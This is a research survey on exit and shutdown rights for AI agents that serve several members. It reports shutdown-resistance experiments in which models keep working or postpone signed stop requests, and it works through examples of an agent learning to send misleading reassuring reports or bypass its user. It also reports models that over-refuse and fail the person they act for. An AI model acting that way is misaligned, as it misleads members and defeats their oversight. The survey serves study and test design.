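
Some agents may choose not to learn what members want, even when the information is free. The argument that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and that agents that give extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Deference is therefore not guaranteed. These points don't establish how often it would fail, but Neth argues that misleading signals are common enough to make failure a practical concern.

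When an agent serves several members, they can also gain by lying. A single operator who shares the robot's payoff gains nothing by deceiving it. But if the joint agent weighs Chloe's reported loss against an L of 30, she can get out by reporting a loss of 31. Fickinger and colleagues warn that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to robots that serve several people, and that such people may misrepresent what they want. In a companion paper, they prove that people reveal their preferences honestly through their own work if it earns them a large enough share of their rewards, because they would lose too much by pretending. By that logic, how Chloe runs her own shop is better evidence than what she tells the agent. A fee of L avoids the problem on her side, because she only has to decide whether leaving is worth the fee.

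### When the agent knows things that Chloe does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely.

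| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can base the decision only on the version, and does best by allowing the code on 2.0 and refusing it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best joint plan has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

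The same reasoning applies when the action is keeping Chloe in rather than running the code. She knows how her own shop is doing, and the agent knows which contracts are coming. When the agent's private information suggests that keeping her in would be at worst a small mistake, it does best by not offering her the choice, even if nobody else's interests are involved.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows, or can be told, everything relevant that the assistant knows. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows, or can be told, everything relevant that the human knows. An agent that shows Chloe all its books and forecasts can therefore leave the decision to her, but if she explains her reasons to it in full, it no longer needs her decision. By contrast, the causal version of the compensating term worked better when she gave her reasons.

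Between these extremes, giving the user more information can mean that the user decides less often. In a variant of the file example, the user at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always asks. When the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If the user also fails to realise that being asked is itself a clue, extra information can even lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep the user uninformed. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their results also assume a single round and a payoff that both sides share, whereas coalition members do not share a payoff.

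Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A joint agent that has handled Chloe's orders for years has many such sources. It becomes less uncertain about what she wants as it serves her, so it has less reason to let her decide.

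### When the agent's model of Chloe is wrong

Uncertainty helps only if the agent's range of possibilities includes the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a case in which it does not. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an AI system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In 10% of systems, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice.

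The faulty system causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, so the system as a whole is not worth using. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because shutting down is no better in any world it considers possible. If the designers instead hard-wire obedience, the human can request the safe action and shut down any system that does something else, for an average payoff of 0.9. This fails if the system can find a route that avoids the point where the human can stop it.

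The same error in Chloe's part of the objective would make the agent believe that staying is worth 30 or 20 to her, when it is really worth 30 or −20. The agent would then treat any notice from her as a mistake and keep her in, even if Ana and Ben would lose nothing by her leaving. Members want an exit right partly to protect themselves from an agent that has misunderstood them, but this misunderstanding would stop Chloe from leaving.

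Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it. For the shopkeepers, separate software would accept Chloe's signed notice and release her share without consulting the agent's estimate of her welfare. Uncertainty about her wishes could still help the agent serve her better while she stays, but her exit would not depend on it.

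### Separate agents after a split

After Chloe leaves, she may hire her own agent, while Ana and Ben keep the old one. Each agent might defer to its owner when tested alone, but that wouldn't tell us how the two will behave together.

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied two agents that can each ask one human for guidance. They found, counterintuitively, that when the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent may ask for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational.

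Agrawal and colleagues treat the question more generally, again with one human in charge of all the agents. They call an agent individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, it would rather wait for approval than act or switch itself off. They call a group corrigible if two conditions hold. First, everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every equilibrium where no agent randomises, waiting must be at least as good for each agent as its alternatives.

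If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is (Corollary 2). One agent's contribution is then the same whether the other acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out of the comparison between those options. The result extends to any number of agents.

The result is fragile because one agent's action can change whether another waits. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, with a variance of 1 and β = 1. The threshold is 0.5, so it waits. But suppose a second agent can also act, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55 on average, which is above the threshold, so the first agent acts without asking. In general, an agent waits while another acts only if its marginal contribution meets the single-agent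 condition for waiting.

Differences in belief can have the same effect. Agrawal and colleagues describe two advertising agents that share a budget under one marketing manager. Each is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. An agent acting alone slightly prefers to ask the manager before launching, by 0.49 to 0.48. When both agents are involved, each fears that the manager will run only the other campaign, so both launch without asking. This is the only equilibrium without randomisation.

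If Chloe and her former partners have separate suppliers and separate customers, their case is additive, and each delegate should still be willing to ask its owner after the split. But former members of one purchasing group are likely to want the same stock from the same wholesalers, so the value of one side's order depends on what the other side does.

The published model does not cover this directly, because the two delegates now serve different people, and Agrawal and colleagues expect that to make things harder. An example in an earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues comes closer. Two nations each have an AI system for responding to cyberattacks, and each system can act at once or consult its government. Applied to the two delegates, with ordering stock in place of responding to an attack, the payoffs to either one are:

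| | The other orders at once | The other asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Order at once | 3 | 4 |
| Ask first | 2 | 6 |

If each delegate expects the other to ask its owner, both ask and get 6. If each expects the other to order at once, both order at once and get 3. With these payoffs, a delegate asks only if it puts the chance that the other will order at once below two thirds. Its willingness to defer therefore depends on what it expects a competitor to do, even when its objective and its view of its owner stay the same.

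The joint agent faced no such race because it placed one order for everybody. The split can therefore cause both sides a loss that testing the two delegates separately would not reveal, and an estimate of L that assumes both will keep asking their owners would be too low. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it might help to let agents move in turn, so that the first could show it is waiting, or to use rewards that make each agent bear the losses it causes the other. A settlement could include such terms for the wholesalers that both sides still use, but the members would have to agree on them before the two delegates start to compete.

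## Departures during training, and tests on current models

In the cases discussed so far, engineers write down the agent's objective and the agent works out what to do. An agent trained by reinforcement learning instead tries actions and repeats the ones that earn rewards. If members leave while it is still learning, it can find out which of its actions tend to come before a departure. It may then learn to avoid or repeat those actions, even though nobody gave it a goal about who belongs.

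### Learning under interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem for an operator who sometimes stops a robot. The robot can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains on half of the trips outside, and the operator then switches the robot off and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn an average of 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

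Their remedy overrides the agent's choice of action and leaves its observations alone, so that to the learning algorithm it looks as if the agent chose the odd action itself. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function, which determines when to interrupt, for example when the operator sends a signal;
- an interruption policy, which the agent follows in the meantime, such as stepping back from a cliff;
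- a probability that the agent obeys the signal, which starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

The probability of obeying an interruption starts below 1 because an agent that always obeyed in some situation might never find out what else it could do there. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule of rising probabilities still lets it learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Interruptions may bias the agent during learning, but the bias must vanish over time.

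Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible (Theorem 14) and that Sarsa is not (Theorem 15). Both are standard algorithms that keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the situation it led to. Q-learning values that situation by the best action available there, while Sarsa values it by the action the agent actually takes next. If the operator forces the agent to waste its next step, Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, therefore lowers its estimate for the action that led there. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one (Theorem 17).

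For example, an agent can stay in one spot and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, or move on and earn 1 per step, with each step counting half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator makes the agent waste a step at least half the time after it moves, moving on is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts the interruptions as part of its task therefore stays where it is, and the operator never gets to interrupt it.

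*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result to any rule that replaces the agent's chosen action. Methods that solve the same equation as Q-learning learn the best policy for a world without overrides. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, learn the best policy given the overrides. That policy may include hiding from the supervisor or disabling the switch. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible. The question matters for current systems because developers usually train language models by adjusting the policy directly.

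Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores overrides when it learns will not notice or avoid damage to itself, because it learns as if all its chosen actions still worked. A purchasing agent could likewise sign away its ability to release Chloe's stock and keep valuing its options as if it still had that ability.

### Why a departure is not an interruption

After an interruption, the robot goes back to the same job, but when Chloe leaves, her stock and orders go with her and the agent's reward changes. No override of the agent's actions can represent that. Her departure is an event in the world, and Q-learning learns from such events just as Sarsa does. The proofs also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other and try every action there an unlimited number of times. If Chloe leaves for good, the agent can never get back to a situation that includes her.

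Suppose the agent sends Chloe a report on the group's prospects. A candid report earns 10 now, because she can adjust her orders in time, but she then leaves with probability 0.2. A reassuring report earns 8 and never makes her leave. The agent's future is worth 100 with her and 60 without her.

| | Candid report | Reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 10 | 8 |
| Chance that she leaves | 0.2 | 0 |
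| Score learned from all the data | 10 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 102 | 8 + 100 = 108 |
| Score with departures removed | 10 + 100 = 110 | 8 + 100 = 108 |

An ordinary learner therefore learns to reassure her. It can do this without a concept of deception, once it has seen enough reports to learn which kind comes before departures. With these payoffs, it reassures her whenever the chance that she leaves after a candid report is above 5%.

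The same process can teach the agent to push the member out. If the future were worth 130 without her, a candid report would score 116. A discouraging report that earned 8 and gave her an even chance of leaving would score 123, so the agent would learn to send the discouraging one. With departures removed, the candid report scores higher, at 110 against 108.

### Several learners and the removal of interrupted steps

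The idea of removing such data comes from work on groups of agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars and lowers their rewards. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it, even when there is snow on the road. A member can end up in the same position if her notice to leave would still take effect but the agent has learned to keep her in circumstances where she won't give it.

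When several agents learn together, what is best for one depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues cannot define safety by the optimal policy. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that every agent can try every action in every situation an unlimited number of times despite interruptions, and that what an agent learns from a given step does not depend on how likely interruptions are.

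Whether a group meets the second condition depends on what its agents can observe. Joint-action learners observe every agent's action and estimate the value of each combination. They meet the definition if their update rule does not depend on interruptions, as Q-learning's does not (Theorem 2). Independent learners observe only their own actions, and for them the same rule is not enough (Theorem 3). In the counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match, and interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. The more often the second agent is forced to play 1, the less often the first agent gets a reward for playing 0. The first agent therefore lowers its estimate of 0, because it can't observe what the second agent played. A joint-action learner would record separate values for 0 with 0, which earns the reward, and 0 with 1, which does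 not.

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by sending every agent a signal after each step that shows whether anyone was interrupted. The agents then prune the flagged steps, deleting them before learning (Theorem 4). The shopkeepers would face the same choice if their purchasing agent and warehouse agent learned separately. If Chloe's notice froze her deliveries and the purchasing agent could see only its own orders, it would learn that ordering for her goes badly. Letting it see everything avoids the problem, but joint learning takes a lot of computation because there are so many combinations.

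### What pruning would cost a joint agent

In the report example, pruning made the agent candid. However, the proof behind pruning does not cover departures. It assumes that interruptions depend only on the situation and the actions taken, whereas members often leave because of the outcome.

Suppose a risky order gains 30 or loses 20 with equal probability, so it earns 5 on average, while a safe order always earns 10. Chloe leaves after 80% of the losses and never after a gain. Of 100 risky orders, pruning deletes 40, all of them losses. The remaining 50 gains and 10 losses average about 21.7, so the agent learns to prefer the risky order. This is managing the news again, except that now the failures are missing from the training data. Armstrong and O'Rourke define effective disbelief only for events that the agent cannot influence, but the agent can influence whether a member gives notice.

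El Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a related effect. If every deleted step leads to the same situation, the agent learns that the situation cannot occur. For a joint agent, that situation is the period after Chloe leaves. Its estimates for its possible actions in that period never change from their starting values, so it hasn't learned whether to split the stock records or cancel the joint lease first, and its mistakes affect Ana and Ben as well as Chloe.

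A less drastic fix would copy the corrected version of Sarsa, which keeps the interrupted step and replaces only what comes next. When Chloe leaves, the agent would keep the reward it has just earned and add the value of continuing with her from the actual state of the accounts. If that value is the same after a gain as after a loss, the risky order goes back to 5 and the candid report stays at 110. But someone has to estimate a future in which she stayed, and the compensating term requires the same estimate.

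The agent could learn to handle departures in separate training runs that begin just after a notice, with a reward that counts Chloe's settlement until she receives it. As long as nothing from those runs affects its choices before a notice, it can practise departures without learning to cause or prevent them. But this training doesn't teach it to prepare for them. Before anyone leaves, somebody has to keep stock records that show whose goods are whose. The pruned data contain no case where such records are useful, and the runs that begin after a notice start with whatever records exist, so the standing floor would have to cover this preparation.

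Orseau and Armstrong recognised the same limit. They end by considering interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour's stop every night. In these cases the agent should also limit the harm to its current tasks, and they write that this "may require a completely different solution". A member's departure after a month's notice is an interruption of this kind.

### Shutdown tests on language models

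These theorems concern agents that keep a table of estimates. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions lead it into. For language models, the available evidence comes from observing how they respond when told to stop.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3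 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda reran a similar set-up with clearer instructions in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately, without trying to save its work first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no warning and in 84% when told in advance to accept a shutdown. Compliance reached 100% when it was told that this took precedence over the maths and that it should keep running the command, and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace it. The same wording removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had handed in their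 answers.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were confused about priorities and that the set-up provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. A reader objected in the comments that the worrying part is the model's reasoning that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step this reasoning might lead to. The objection matters for exit because an agent that keeps Chloe from leaving only to complete the quarterly order harms her as much as one that wants to preserve itself. Clear instructions about her notice would also not cover the reports it sends her beforehand.

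The newest of these tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a shutdown request and records the response. It used 50 recordings from each of three software datasets, one of them made up of real developers' conversations. It combined each recording with six wordings of the request, ten cutting points and seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

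Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on the three datasets. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, which had the most failures. It also includes runs without signatures and runs in which the agent read a forged request hidden in a file or query result. In the runs with forged requests, stopping counted as an error.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a forgery |
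|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A signature check matters even more for exit than for shutdown. If an agent accepts unsigned exit notices, a rival could expel Chloe by hiding a forged one in a price list, but if the agent rejects all notices, she cannot leave.

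Agents sometimes failed to comply even when the request was signed. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for instance, verified one request but postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so members who watched only for refusals would miss most of them.

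Biyani and colleagues say that they do not test prevention, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. In the report example, an agent that always reassured Chloe would pass in the same way. The tests also cover only goals given in the prompt, not goals that a model may have picked up in training. In addition, models may behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. Two other models, acting as judges, put the average probability that the finished benchmark transcripts were tests at 95% or more, compared with 79% for the developers' conversations.

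Shutdown tests also miss much of the work of an exit, which begins only when those tests stop. Methods that train an agent to be neutral about how long it runs miss it too, because the purchasing agent keeps running after Chloe leaves.

### Models that serve several users

Other experiments from 2026 do involve several people. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the model's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities within rules about authority and privacy, which is close to a joint agent's objective. They tested 26 models on deciding whose instructions to follow, guarding confidential records, and finding a meeting time that suited everyone.

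Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed than when they agreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. The models also protected privacy less well as a conversation went on, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GLM-5.3, the best model at arranging meetings, still failed in a fifth of cases. Yang and colleagues fixed the weights and the order of authority in advance, and no user leaves in any of the three scenarios. The interfaces they used also had no separate channel for each user, so the model had to identify speakers from labels in the text. An agent with that limitation could attribute Chloe's notice to Ben.

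When Chloe leaves, the agent no longer works for her and may have to negotiate with her as an outsider. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests how well models handle such an outsider. A model acts for one person, whom it must not betray, while a second party presses it for secrets and concessions. Of 13 models, nine did harm in fewer than 20% of cases and three in more than half. Those three rarely leaked anything, but they refused so much that they failed the person they were working for. Neither better prompting nor further training made a model good at avoiding both errors, since less leaking came with more refusing. After an exit, leaking would reveal Ana's and Ben's margins to Chloe, and refusing too much would deny her her own records.

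Handing over work is hard for current models too. The tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026) include agents that report false information and lock shared resources, and a model passes a task only if it also completes a closing handover. Frontier models passed 55% to 67% of the individual checks. GPT-6 Astra passed the most checks but completed only 18.6% of the hard tasks. At least one model often stopped on its own before releasing shared locks or passing on its tasks. Such a model might do well in a shutdown test but still handle an exit badly.

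### A test for exit

A test for exit could combine parts of these experiments. The design below is a proposal, so it has no results yet.

One agent buys for three simulated shopkeepers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, over 20 weeks. The task has four matched versions, which differ only in the signs that Chloe might leave. In the first, she is content. In the second, her messages show that she is thinking of leaving, but she gives no notice. In the third, she sends a signed notice in a randomly chosen week. In the fourth, a supplier's price list contains a forged notice in her name. Each version has two forms, one in which her departure would cost Ana and Ben a lot and one in which they would gain from it.

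| Failure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Obstruction | After a signed notice, count the days until the agent stops acting for Chloe and the new commitments it makes in her name. |
| Persuasion | Compare what it tells her about her prospects with the true figures, which the experimenters know. |
| Neglect | Each week, copy the simulation, give notice in the copy and record what she would receive. |
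| Poor handover | Check whether she gets her stock and records, who takes over each commitment, and whether Ana's and Ben's orders still arrive. |

The matched versions are meant to separate an incentive from a habit, since a model may send reassuring reports to everybody. If 30% of its reports to Chloe are reassuring when the other members would gain from her exit, and 55% are when they would lose, the difference suggests that the agent is trying to keep her. If her service got worse when the others would gain, that would suggest the agent is trying to push her out.

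The neglect score is meant to detect cases like the pooled fund, which the obstruction score would miss. If the agent pools the assets in week 3, the weekly copies show her settlement falling to zero that week, even in runs where she never leaves.

The scoring also has to allow for legitimate behaviour. If Chloe asks whether she would do better outside, the agent should answer honestly, and refusing to answer should count against it. Relaying a better offer from Ana and Ben should not count as persuasion if the offer is real. The versions with a forged notice identify an agent that scores well on obstruction because it releases anyone on weak evidence that they want to leave.

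Building the simulations from recorded conversations of real groups would make the test harder to recognise, as it did in Biyani and colleagues' work. The simulation should also continue for several weeks after Chloe leaves, so that the experimenters can see whether the agent uses what it knows about her margins to outbid her.

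## What members gain from threats, forced departures and exit fees

An agent could pass every part of that test and be neutral about Chloe's departure, while its members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, still care a great deal about who leaves. They can act on their interests by bargaining with one another or by giving the agent instructions.

In the first example, Chloe's exit would cost Ana and Ben a total of 20, so they have a reason to pay her to stay. They may think that fair, since she was earning less inside than she could outside. But a threat can also work when she would lose money by leaving. If she could earn only 25 alone, leaving would cost her 5, but it would still cost Ana and Ben 20, and if they can't see her accounts, they may pay her to stay. She can also demand more by choosing when to threaten. Just before the Christmas order, when the wholesaler has quoted a price for three shops,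 her exit might cost the others 60. That triples the most she can demand, although her own prospects haven't changed.

Critch points out that a party bargaining over a shared machine may exaggerate its best alternative to win a higher weight. An exit right gives members this incentive every season, rather than only until they sign. Where the core is empty, no bargain would end the threats to leave for long.

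Ana and Ben can use the agent against Chloe. They could tell it to put all three names on a long lease, which would make it harder for her to leave, or to order stock that suits their shops and leaves hers half empty, which would push her to leave. The compensating term removes the agent's own motive to do either, but gives it no reason to examine Ana and Ben's motives. The standing floor would stop the lease if it cut her settlement, but would not stop the stock orders.

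### Whether to write exit into the agreement

Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about whether a federation's constitution should let a region secede. In *Constitutionalism and Secession*, Sunstein (1991) advised the Eastern European countries then drafting new constitutions to leave the right out. Sunstein sees a constitution as a way for people to put some questions beyond dispute so that they can govern themselves on the rest. If any region may leave, an ordinary disagreement can turn into one about leaving. That raises the stakes of daily decisions, weakens the case for compromise and creates "dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation".

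The main argument for a right to leave is that it deters oppression and offers an escape from it. Sunstein replies that more direct protections usually achieve this, and that where they fail, a region can negotiate its departure or fall back on a right of revolution. He accepts that many regions have a strong moral claim to secede. He prefers a qualified right to a general one, but thinks it best if every region gives up the right.

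For Chloe, the direct protections would be the standing floor, a rule about honesty and perhaps a veto over large contracts. An exit right also covers abuses that these protections miss because the members didn't think of them when they wrote the agreement.

Sunstein's advice assumes that the wording of a constitution affects what people do. In *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, Chen and Ordeshook (1994) asked how it could, given that a federation has to enforce its own constitution. In their model, three regions produce more together than apart, but one receives less than it could earn alone. Each period, that region decides whether to secede, and the other two each decide whether to punish it. If both punish, the region has to stay and takes a smaller share for that period, while the punishers bear a cost. If either refuses, the federation breaks up for good.

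Suppose each shopkeeper would earn 40 a season if the group broke up, while the group pays Ana and Ben 90 each and Chloe 30. If Ana and Ben punish Chloe for trying to leave, she gets 20 that season and they each get 80, which is 95 minus a cost of 15.

If Ana expects Ben to let Chloe go, she gains nothing by punishing alone, so she also lets Chloe go, and Chloe leaves for her 40. If Ana expects Ben to punish, her own decision determines whether the group survives. She prefers 80 this season and 90 in each later season to 40 every season, so she punishes, and Chloe stays because she expects this. Both patterns are Nash equilibria under the same payoffs. Members can use a written clause to settle which one occurs, because it lets each of them know what to expect of the others.

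Chen and Ordeshook claim only that a secession clause can matter under certain conditions. The region must receive less than it could get alone but more than it would get under punishment, and punishing it must harm the punishers little enough to be worthwhile. They concede that their model doesn't explain why a region would join on such terms, and suggest treating those terms as a bad situation that arises after it joins.

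A clause coded into a joint agent goes further than an agreed text because it can remove one means of punishment. If the agent releases Chloe's stock whenever she gives notice, Ana and Ben can't use the agent to keep it from her, whatever they expect of each other. They could still ask a wholesaler to cut off her credit. On that matter, an agreed text would work as Chen and Ordeshook describe.

A vague rule on exit may be worse than either a right to leave or a ban. Ginsburg (2019) reports that constitutional ambiguity about secession helps separatist movements gather support and leads to more violence, without improving their chances. He reports that the disputes over Catalonia and Iraqi Kurdistan fit this pattern. The shopkeeper example illustrates one possible reason. If Chloe believes the others will let her go, while Ana and Ben each expect the other to punish her, she tries to leave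 and fails. She gets 20 that season and they get 80 each, so all three do worse than if she had never tried.

### How a fairly good exit option can hurt everyone

Exit can do harm even if nobody uses it as a threat. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, models a federation whose members each gain by contributing a little less than they should. They see only a noisy overall result, not exactly what the others contribute. When the result looks bad enough, they all cut their contributions for a while as a punishment. Because of the noise, this sometimes happens even when nobody has done anything unusual.

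Harsher punishments make members contribute more. In Bednar's numerical example with three governments, each holds back a ninth of its contribution. By the same formula, halving the punishment would raise that to two ninths.

Membership is least attractive when a punishment has just begun. If a member would rather leave than endure the punishment, the group must soften its punishments to keep her, and then everyone contributes less. Suppose full cooperation is worth 50 to each member in normal times and 20 at the start of a punishment, and softer punishments can raise the lower value to at most 30.

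| Value of leaving | Result | Each member receives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Exit changes nothing. | 50 |
| 20 to 30 | The group survives with softer punishments and less cooperation. | Less than 50 |
| 30 to 50 | The group breaks up. | The value of leaving, which is below 50 |
| Above 50 | The group breaks up. | More than 50 |

Every member is therefore worse off with an exit option worth between 20 and 50 than with no exit option. Bednar concludes that when a union is better for its members than the alternatives, they should make leaving as costly as possible.

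The advice suits some joint agents better than others. If the purchasing agent can see who has failed to pay, it can take the money from that member's deposit instead of punishing the whole group. A deposit also works against a member who defaults and then leaves. But if the agent relies on things it cannot check, such as whether each shop forecasts its sales honestly, the members may have only collective punishment available. Bednar's model also assumes identical members with equally good exit options, so it leaves out the case in which a strong member exploits a weak one.

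### Why a weaker member may need a way out before she joins

In *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) examine that case and challenge the prevailing view that constitutions should omit a right to secede. They extend Chen and Ordeshook's model by letting the members decide how to divide what they produce. Each period, one of two states is in power and proposes a division. The other can accept it, or refuse and cause a deadlock that hurts both.

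Suppose Ana and Chloe can each earn 40 alone, or 100 together. A deadlock would leave each with 30. Ana is in charge in 85% of seasons, and both value earnings next season at 90% of the same earnings this season.

If Chloe can't leave, Ana offers her only 30, because Chloe would get no more than that by refusing. Chloe does the same to Ana when her turn comes. But Chloe's turns are rare, so she averages 36 a season, less than the 40 she earns alone, and she refuses to join. Ana could promise to be more generous, but Chloe has no reason to believe that Ana would keep the promise once Chloe had joined.

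If each of them now has a right to leave at a one-off cost of 2, an offer of 30 would make Chloe leave, so Ana has to raise it.

| | No right to leave | Right to leave at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe's share when Ana is in charge | 30 | 35.1 |
| Chloe's share when she is in charge | 70 | 70 |
| Chloe's average | 36 | 40.3 |
| Ana's average | 64 | 59.7 |
| Does Chloe join? | No | Yes |

The exit right also leaves Ana better off, because without it she would be alone and earning 40. With these numbers, Chloe would join without the right only if Ana were in charge in at most 75% of seasons, and the right raises that limit to about 94%.

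Nobody leaves in this model. The exit right works through the offers Ana makes to prevent an exit, which Sunstein might call blackmail. The bargaining move is the same in both accounts, but here the threat brings Chloe's average to roughly what she could have earned alone, whereas a threat made before the Christmas order would get her a share of money that the others stand to lose only because they relied on her.

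Leventoglu and colleagues agree with Sunstein that equal representation or similar rules can serve the same purpose. They suggest that few constitutions contain a secession clause because weaker members may doubt that stronger ones would honour it, and because many federations began with conquest. Treaties between sovereign states are closer to voluntary agreements, and 60% of the 142 treaties in a sample they cite had an exit clause. They also note that Burma's constitution of the late 1940s and Ethiopia's of 1994 recognised a right to secede after smaller ethnic groups had insisted on one.

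A joint agent might also supply the missing promise. If neither member can change the agent's weights alone, Ana can't cut Chloe's share to 30 whenever she is in charge. Chloe would then need the exit right mainly to protect herself from Ana's influence outside the weights, such as her instructions or forecasts.

### Setting the fee

If Chloe's exit fee equals what Ana and Ben would lose when she leaves, she gains little by threatening to go, because they have no reason to pay her to stay. The same fee also stops the agent from blocking her exit. But if the fee is still 20 in the week when they would lose 60, she can bargain over the other 40.

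The same fee can remove the protection that a weaker member needs. In the example with Ana and Chloe, raising the cost of leaving from 2 to 10 would lower the limit at which Chloe is willing to join to 75%, where it was without any exit right. No single fee is best against both ransom and exploitation, so the members have to judge which is more likely.

Chloe's other ways of leaving also limit the fee. Suppose leaving is worth 15 to her before any payment and would leave Ana and Ben 20 worse off. She could give notice and pay a fee of 20, or clear her goods out of the shared warehouse overnight and stop answering calls. The second route costs her 12 in legal bills and lost goodwill, and raises the others' loss to 30.

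| | Chloe | Ana and Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She leaves and pays a fee of 20 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| She leaves overnight | +3 | −30 | −27 |
| She leaves and pays a fee of 11 | +4 | −9 | −5 |

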